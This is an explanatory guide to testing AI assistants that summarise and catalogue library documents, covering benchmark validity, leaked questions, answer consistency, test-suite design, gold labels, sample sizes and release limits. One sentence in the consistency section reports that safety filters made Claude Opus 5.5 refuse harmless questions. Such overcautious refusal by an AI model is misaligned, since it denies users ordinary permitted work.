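| Use convenience sampling, at least in part | 27.0% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Convenience sampling means using whatever questions are easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones. Similarly, a high score on a test built from modern, typed reports is weak evidence that a model can handle scanned council minutes.

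A benchmark may be valid even if it was published without evidence of validity. The review covered papers only through 2024 and left out tests that companies released without publishing at these conferences. But a buyer can't assume that someone has checked whether a test's content matches its name.

#### How the test differs from the job

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a more detailed way of evaluating AI, points out that relying on an aggregate score means assuming the test conditions match the conditions of use. For document work, they often don't. A typical general test has short questions and short answers. The Eastmere assistant may receive a 50-page scan and have to write 20 claims or fill in a long list, which gives it more chances to make a mistake or stop early.

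A benchmark's scoring rule may also differ from the one the task needs. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching is too strict for many free-text fields.

Most benchmarks also count every error equally. Suppose, as before, that a wrong page count costs £2 and a wrong ISBN £50. In 100 fields, a model with five wrong page counts costs the library £10, while a more accurate model with four wrong ISBNs costs it £200.

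Earlier results show that the best model can change with the task. In the Structured Output Benchmark, a different model led on each type of material. On ConfidenceBench, the most accurate model gained less from stating its confidence than a less accurate one. The model that led the FACTS suite overall did not lead when working with supplied documents.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can answer easy questions do so every time. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

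The strictest measure is the chance of getting all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is:

(number of ways to choose 4 from *c*) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

Suppose a model answers four questions six times each and makes one mistake, on the fourth question. Its ordinary accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But its chance on the fourth question is 5/15, so the whole group scores only 33%.

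The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict measure, where the gaps between models were also wider.

| Model | One try | All 16 answers right | All 16 right, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
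| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than Carbon, Google's flagship, but their margins of error overlap. Anthropic's safety filters caused about 4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall by blocking harmless questions.

#### Why a catalogue depends on consistency

A library usually runs each report through its assistant once, and a record is correct only if every field is correct. If an assistant gets 97% of fields right and errors are independent, about 216 of 1,000 eight-field records will contain at least one error. Cataloguers still have to find those records, even though the single-try score looks excellent.

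It also matters whether the assistant makes the same mistake every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of questions right on all four tries and 2.1% wrong on all four, so it almost never gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so on about 31% of questions. Repeating the question would catch many of these occasional mistakes, but not consistent ones. If the assistant always misreads one style of title page, a test containing several such pages would show it, and the library could then have a person handle them.

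The 86% doesn't predict results for a catalogue. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so ordinary questions should be easier. People working without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right on one try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people answer consistently.

Scores also depend on the type of input, which is another reason to test on real documents. Visual mistakes made up 73% of wrong answers. The best nine models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure when questions were text only, but 64% to 89% when questions included images. A model could therefore be much more consistent on a library of typed reports than on one of scans.

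### One model with scores of 100% and 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal as it plays. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the standard setup gave 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize explanation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

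ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups using an earlier model. In the standard setup, every company's model has the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much it reasoned, and at least 96.7% in the adapted one.

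Changing the setup may also change which model leads. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 test and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed GPT-5.6's low score to the setup. The Decoder, a news site, reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 beat Claude when OpenAI ran the test with its own settings.

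Both setups are legitimate. The standard one compares models under the same conditions, and the adapted one shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. Buyers need the score from the setup closest to the product they will use, though that product may match neither. The amount of reasoning a model does can matter as much as its tools. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1% at the low reasoning setting, which a library might choose to save money.

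### Leaked questions and saturated tests

If test questions and their answers appear in a model's training text, which researchers call contamination, the model may remember the answers. If 20% of a test has leaked and a model gets all of those questions right but only 70% of the others, it will score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 76%. It would finish ahead of a better model that hadn't seen the questions and scored 74%.

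Bean and colleagues note that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. They cite evidence that models did much worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Keeping some questions secret helps reduce contamination, and Kelly and colleagues hold back 108 of their 136 groups.

Developers can also overfit to a test without seeing its answers. If a company tries 50 training methods and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, some of the gain may apply only to that benchmark. Companies can also publish only their best results. Epoch runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards to reduce this problem, but acknowledges that its index can still overestimate models tuned for benchmarks.

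A saturated test is one on which most leading models score near the maximum. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors, criticized MMLU as saturated because models now score over 90% on it. Epoch's formula shows why saturated tests are poor at ranking models. It predicts that models with capability indices of 143 and 148 will score 38% and 63% on ARC-AGI, while models at 165 and 170 will score 98.4% and 99.4%. Both pairs are five points apart on the index, but a few ambiguous questions could reverse the order of the second pair.

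Tests now saturate quickly. The best score on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 results page was 7.78% in early July 2026, and by late November the page listed six releases at 96% or more.

### The case against private test suites

A buyer who responds to these problems by trusting only a private suite, whether built from its own documents or supplied by a vendor, will face serious weaknesses there too, some of them worse than those of a good public benchmark.

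Many private test suites are small. One category in *Humanity's First Exam* has 18 groups of questions. Three models tied for first in that category with 88.9%, and the 95% interval for each ran from about 72% to 100%. A library with 18 test documents would have similar trouble telling good assistants apart.

Private suites also rarely get an outside audit, whereas outsiders can find the errors in a public test. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of questions that people could solve, but their own audit removed 115 of them for problems such as unclear wording, wrong answers or unreliable grading. That share is probably higher than usual, because they had selected questions that models got wrong, and a wrong gold label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Still, a test that a library writes in a week and never checks will almost certainly contain some bad items.

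A vendor can also easily shape a private test to favour its product, by choosing documents its software handles well or by running the test several times and reporting the best result. Self-run tests on public questions have the same weakness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran one model on each game, tried a second model on games that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, and most of their gain probably came from the software around the models. But a buyer would need to know the rule before comparing that 99% with a result from a single run.

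These are good reasons to be wary of a vendor's suite, and to have someone outside the project check the library's own. But a general score still can't replace a task test, because even a larger maths benchmark won't measure whether page 7 supports a claim. The two can be used together. If a model near the top of the general rankings comes last in a private suite, the tester should first look for bad items or a faulty setup. If two models tie in the private suite, the general score is a reasonable tie-breaker.

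### A general score beside the four task measures

In this table, "inflate" means making an assistant look better than it is.

| Measure | Question answered | Unit | Denominator | What can inflate it | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score | How well does the model do across public tests? | Test question, or a whole benchmark in an index | All questions or benchmarks included | Leaked questions, tuning for the test, a favourable setup | Which models to shortlist |
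| Source support | Do the given or cited texts back the claims? | Claim | All claims that need support, with or without citations | Leaving out difficult claims, a lenient judge | How much of each document a person must check |
| Field validity | Are the values well formed, permitted and correct? | Field | All fields the schema requires, including those that should be null | Leaving out failed records, too many easy fields | Which fields to automate |
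| Real names | Do the named things exist? | Name | All names that a suitable registry could confirm | Accepting partial matches, testing only famous names | Whether to add a look-up step |
| Stated confidence | Does confidence match accuracy and separate right answers from wrong ones? | Answer with a stated confidence | All answers with a stated confidence | Testing on easy documents, reporting only calibration or only discrimination | Where to set the review threshold |

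## Building the test suite

A task suite is a set of test items and scoring rules for one assistant's actual job. The Eastmere assistant is again the example.

### Start with the decisions people make

The tester first asks who uses the output and what they decide from it.

| User | Decision | Faults that could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Council finance officer | Whether to ask for more money | A wrong cost, or no mention of a cost rise |
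| Maintenance manager | Whom to call about the wall | An invented engineer, or the wrong person's name |
| Cataloguer | Which fields to accept unchecked | A wrong value with high confidence |
| Library reader | Which report to open | A wrong date or subject heading |

This list keeps the suite short. The briefing's choice of synonyms doesn't affect any of the council's decisions, so the suite can leave out items on style. It should still test for omissions, because a briefing that omits the extra cost could mislead the finance officer as badly as one that gives the wrong figure.

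### Read real outputs before writing the rules

Next, the tester reads perhaps 50 real outputs beside their source reports, describes each fault in plain words, and groups the faults by type. Fifty outputs have a 92% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of documents, but a 39% chance of including one that affects 1%.

*Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a team at Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit, that wrote scoring rules for its lesson planner before studying the planner's errors. Most of the faults the rules covered never occurred, so the team labelled a lot of data it didn't need. It also built a test to catch lesson plans with two learning goals instead of one, a fault that disappeared when the team changed the prompt.

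Reading the outputs also shows whether a low score comes from the assistant, the scoring or the input. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored 103 summaries of data that patients had entered in an app. Some scored very low for completeness, which suggested that they left out important medical facts. The team read them and found that the main reason was that they didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London separately marked some summaries down for dosing errors, but the model that wrote the summaries had never received the medication details the clinicians expected to see.

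### Rank the faults by harm

Safety engineers rank faults with a method called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted it for hospital discharge summaries in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. Eight experts drew up a list of 14 types of fault from published research and brainstorming, so the list could include rare faults that a sample of 50 outputs would probably miss. Reviewers used five-point scales to rate how often a fault occurs, how much harm it does and how hard it is to detect.

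Engineers often multiply the three scores. For Eastmere, the result might look like this, with 5 as the worst score on each scale.

| Fault | Frequency | Harm | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rise left out | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Wrong cost | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong publisher | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Invented engineer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Impossible date | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

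The product is only a rough guide. A rare but severe fault (1 × 5 × 2) scores 10, the same as a frequent but minor one (5 × 1 × 2), so the suite should include every fault with a harm score of 5, whatever its product.

Adobe uses a simpler ranking for an assistant that answers marketers' questions. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, put answers that look right but are wrong in the most serious class, and aim to keep them below 5%. Answers that look wrong are less serious, especially if the user can get a right one by rephrasing the question. This ranking is quick to apply, but it ignores the size of the harm, so a wrong page count and a wrong cost would both be in the top class if they looked right.

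### The kinds of test item

The suite needs several kinds of item, because a random sample of reports will contain few of the difficult cases.

- **Typical documents.** The tester samples these from the archive by type and length. Suppose 70% of Eastmere's documents are short reports, 20% are long reports and 10% are scanned minutes, with error rates of 2%, 6% and 15%. The overall rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.1 × 15%, or 4.1%. If the suite has equal numbers of each type, a plain average would give 7.7%, so the tester has to weight the results.
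- **Documents that lack a requested fact.** The tester can delete the finish date from a copy of a real report, after checking that it doesn't appear elsewhere in the document. The right answer is then null in the record, or a statement in the briefing that the report gives no date.
- **Sources that contradict each other.** One council paper says the wall will be ready in December and a later one says March. The library must decide beforehand whether the briefing should give both dates or only the later one.
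- **Near-identical names.** A report might mention both Thomas Weld and Tomas Wells, or phases 1 and 2 of the same project. A registry look-up can't catch a mix-up between two real people.
- **Planted errors.** These test the checkers. The tester takes an output that people have confirmed is right and changes one thing, such as a 14% cost rise to 40%.

As with prompts about things that don't exist, the tester should report the special items separately from the typical documents.

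#### What planted errors can and can't show

The tester gives the checker both the altered outputs and the originals, to measure its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate.

Different checkers catch different errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of medical AI agents. A rule-based program found 71% of them, a majority vote of judge models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The benchmark's own grader found 91% but missed all 38 cases where an agent had skipped a laboratory check.

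Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The system withheld every planted error that a code-based check was meant to catch and 70% to 90% of those meant for a judge model, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced on its own. It had also withheld about a third or more of the correct answers before errors were planted in them, so the results for planted errors overstate how well it detects them.

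Omissions are especially hard for judges to detect. The best set-ups in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found only 25% to 37% of the facts that researchers had removed from clinical notes. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges found most planted false statements but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. A judge can compare a false statement with the source, but to find an omission it needs a record of what should have been there, which the list of required points described earlier provides.

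Checkers should also receive one document at a time, or a few at most. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the errors planted in academic papers when it read the papers one at a time, but 2.8% when it read them in large batches.

### Write the gold labels and settle disputes

Gold labels take most of the work. For Eastmere, the procedure could be:

1. A cataloguer and a flood engineer write a labelling guide with examples of right, wrong and borderline answers.
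2. Two qualified people label each item independently, and the tester measures their agreement, as when validating a judge. For catalogue fields, they work from the report without seeing the assistant's values, which might influence them.
3. A senior colleague settles the disagreements and adds the reason for each decision to the guide.
4. If an item has several acceptable answers, the label lists them all. If nobody can say what the right answer is, the tester drops the item.

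Low agreement often means the guide is unclear. At Nova Escola, two labellers agreed less often than they would have by chance. The team rewrote its rules with teaching specialists and labelled the data again. In the study by Bednarczyk and colleagues, reviewers also agreed more in the second round than in the first.

Splitting a vague question into smaller ones can also help. Maharaj and colleagues have labellers answer a series of more objective questions instead of rating an error's severity directly. A decision tree turns the answers into a severity class, and experts settle disagreements. Eastmere's labellers could answer "Does page 7 give this figure?" and "Would the right figure change the budget request?" instead of "Is this a serious error?"

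#### Why experts should take part from the start

A team without experts can choose a measure that penalises good answers. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with those of a doctor and a political consultant on 64 questions. On the medical questions, the doctor's answers scored considerably worse for "hallucination" than the model's, mainly because the score treats a high density of factual claims as a risk. The doctor's answers averaged 14.9 on that measure and the model's averaged 5.0. The doctor also cited no sources and, when pressed for one, gave medical school as the source.

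The political consultant helped write the political questions, while the researchers wrote the medical ones and brought in the doctor only to answer them. Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the beginning. The study is weak evidence about when to involve experts, because it included only one doctor and didn't compare test suites built with early and late expert help. But it shows that a plausible-looking score can rank a doctor below a chatbot, and a doctor could have pointed out the problem before anyone collected data.

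The most useful thing an expert can supply is a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,050 samples from 11 professional tasks. Experts developed the rubrics for six of the tasks, and the team adapted established evaluation rules for the others. The rubric for summarising legal cases, which took over ten hours to write, requires details such as the cause of action (the legal basis for the claim) and the remedy sought.

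The best of the 11 models had an F1 of only 26.8% against these rubrics, although the models' answers addressed over 67% of the required points. A checker that only looked for the right headings would have missed most of the errors. The models are now old, and the team chose difficult samples, so the scores are weak evidence of how current assistants perform.

Experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, which is true for an AI company but doesn't help a town library. They also argue, more relevantly for Eastmere, that expert labels can be reused with every new model and need changing only when the facts or rules do.

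### How many items are enough?

Suppose the assistant makes no errors on 300 independent items. Its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an assistant with that rate would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 items without an error:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 items with no errors.

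Claims from the same document, like fields, tend to be wrong together. For documents with *m* claims each and a correlation of *r* between claims in the same document, the number of independent claims that would give the same information is:

effective number = total claims / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 100 documents, 20 claims in each and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same document, the effective sample size is 2,000 / 4.8, or about 417. If 10% of the claims are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 2,000 independent claims.

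It is therefore better to check a few claims from many documents than many claims from a few.

| Documents | Claims checked in each | Total claims | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 714 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,111 |

The tester should choose claims at random from each document. If labelling a claim from a new document takes much longer than labelling another claim from a document already in use, the middle row may be the best compromise.

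Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to report a standard error with every score and to adjust it when questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

Judge models add another source of error. A different judge, or the same judge with a reworded prompt, may give a different score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Scoring more outputs with the same judge and prompt doesn't reduce this error.

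### Comparing two versions

When a team changes the assistant, it should run the old and new versions on the same items and compare them item by item. Suppose the results on 200 documents, each marked right or wrong, are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 161 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 17 | 17 |

The old version scores 83% and the new one 89%. If the tester treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of documents, the 95% interval for the six-point improvement runs from about −1 to 13 points, so there may be no improvement. Comparing the versions document by document narrows the interval to 1.5–10.5 points, because both versions did equally well on 178 documents and the difficulty of those documents no longer affects the comparison.

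Miller recommends this paired comparison and gives a formula for the number of items needed. In one example with plausible numbers, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Most libraries couldn't label that many documents, so they should expect to detect only larger differences.

Repeated runs also help because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In another of Miller's examples, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, to get steadier results unless the assistant will also use the lower setting. A lower temperature could change how the model behaves.

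*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) later measured how much each method helps. The table gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant on a test of 164 programming questions, for models that answer about half correctly.

| Comparison | One run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Question by question | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

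A test would detect a true difference of exactly this size only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the difference must be about 1.4 times as large. On benchmarks such as programming and mathematics tests, Wang found that variation between runs usually affected comparisons more than the choice of questions did. A team can check whether this also holds for its own documents by running 20 or 30 of them five times each. More runs can't make up for a type of document that is missing from the suite.

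Another problem is that testing many versions makes false positives more likely. Five versions make ten pairs, and if the versions are equally good and the comparisons are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one pair will differ significantly at the usual 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of versions and corrects for this.

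### Set a separate limit for each measure

Averaging the measures lets good results on one offset dangerous results on another. Suppose the library sets a limit for each measure and then tests two versions of the Eastmere assistant. The name test covers 400 documents with 2,000 names, because much of the look-up is automatic, and the other tests use 100 documents.

| Measure | Limit for release | Version A | Version B |
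|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with source support | At least 93% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Required points covered | At least 80% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| Correct field values | At least 92% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Names that exist | At least 99% | 99.8% | **98.0%** |
| Correct values among fields accepted without review | At least 95% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Average | None | 95.2% | 97.1% |

Version B fails because it invented 40 of the 2,000 names, compared with four for version A, even though it has the higher average and does better on four of the five measures. Version A passes every limit, even at the pessimistic end of a 95% interval that allows for a correlation of 0.2 within documents.

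Weighting the average wouldn't solve the problem. Names would have to count more than six times as much as each other measure for version A to score higher. With that weighting, a version that invented no names but left out most of the required points could also get a high score.

A strict limit can also block a version that is better in most ways. The team should find out why the version failed before rejecting it for good. Adding a registry look-up to version B might remove most of the invented names, and the team could then test it again. But the team shouldn't relax the limit after seeing the results, because it could do that for any version it liked.

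#### When a judge does the counting

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to turn a limit on the true error rate into a limit on the share of claims a judge flags. Suppose the library allows at most 5% unsupported claims, and its judge flags 80% of unsupported claims and 5% of supported ones. The limit on the share flagged is then 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 8.75%.

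The tester then has to lower the limit on flags, because the judge's error rates are estimates. Suppose those estimates come from 50 unsupported and 100 supported labelled claims, and the judge has scored 1,000 of the assistant's claims. To keep the chance of passing a bad assistant to about 5%, the tester has to lower the limit to 5.0%. That equals the judge's false-alarm rate, so even a perfect assistant would fail about half the time. With 400 supported claims instead of 100, the limit would be 6.5%, and a very good assistant would usually pass. These figures assume the claims are independent, and the limit should be lower if errors cluster within documents.

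### One team's 18 rounds of testing

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), a company team with a tool that writes notes from medical consultations, give an unusually full account of their testing in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 recorded consultations between a doctor and a patient, and used GPT-4 to write the notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each sentence of every note against the transcript and looked for relevant facts that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The team classed an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

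Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.5%) contained hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of those omissions were major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions, so a test that checked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

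| Experiment | Method | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 5 | List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 8 | Structured prompt with more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 11 | JSON output with detailed style rules | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Listing the facts before writing the note made every count worse, and the team rejected it. Separate counts are useful because a single total can hide a trade-off between types of error. Experiment 11 had far fewer major errors in total than Experiment 8, but one more major hallucination, and a doctor who trusts the note may prefer a missing detail to an invented one.

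With only 25 notes per experiment, the fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. The rise from four to 25 is much harder to explain by chance, although several of the errors may have come from the same notes. The team also refined its prompts on the same consultations it used for scoring, so results on new consultations could be worse.

Asgari and colleagues say the notes from their best experiments had fewer errors than notes written by people, for which an earlier study found an average of one error and four omissions. Part of this advantage comes from counting only major errors. With minor ones included, experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note and experiment 11 had 2.2. Both are still below four, but the earlier study used different labellers and rules.

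### Keep the suite up to date

A suite becomes less useful as developers learn its contents and users bring new kinds of documents. Adobe therefore keeps two sets of labelled examples from real use. Developers can use one at any time but save the other for a final test before launching a change. Maharaj and colleagues add new examples to both sets every quarter.

Even a held-back set can give inflated scores if it is used repeatedly. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions on 200 held-back items and picks the best. If their true score is 90% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 94% on average, through luck alone. The team should choose between versions on the development set and run only the chosen one on the held-back set.

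The whole suite should run again after any change to the model, the prompt or the retrieval step, since a change meant to fix one fault can cause others. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause of a new fault easier to find. To reduce labelling, Adobe replays old questions through the new version and has people focus on cases where the answer or an internal decision has changed.

The UK government followed a similar rule for GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from official guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the retrieved pages. Each change had to improve at least one without worsening any of the others. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and that the assistant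 now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Staff scored 1,084 questions and answers by hand in the first public pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second. Neither post gives a minimum score required for wider release, so readers can't tell whether 90% was a target or the latest result.

Faults that users find should become new test items. If a briefing takes its cost from an out-of-date table in a report, the tester can add that report to the development set and similar reports to the held-back set, to check that a fix works on more than one document. The tester should score these items separately from the random sample. Otherwise the assistant's score will fall as difficult cases accumulate, even if its work hasn't changed.

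People also need to check a random sample of live output. Nova Escola runs its automatic tests every day on 2% of live traffic, which may be enough for a service with about a million monthly users. If the Eastmere assistant processes 500 reports a month, a 2% sample is ten reports, which have about a 10% chance of including a fault that affects one report in a hundred. Checking 60 reports a month raises the chance to 45%, and to 84% over three months. A small library should therefore check a fixed number of reports each month rather than a percentage.

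A carefully chosen sample can be smaller than a random one. Adobe used a program to pick answers that together represented the full range of questions and answers. In its tests, 450 answers chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate of the share of each type of error as 640 random ones. Outputs that users complain about or that a checker flags help find new faults, but they contain more errors than ordinary output, so they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. If the random sample shows that a measure has fallen below its release limit, the library can go back to the previous version or have people check every document until the team fixes the problem.
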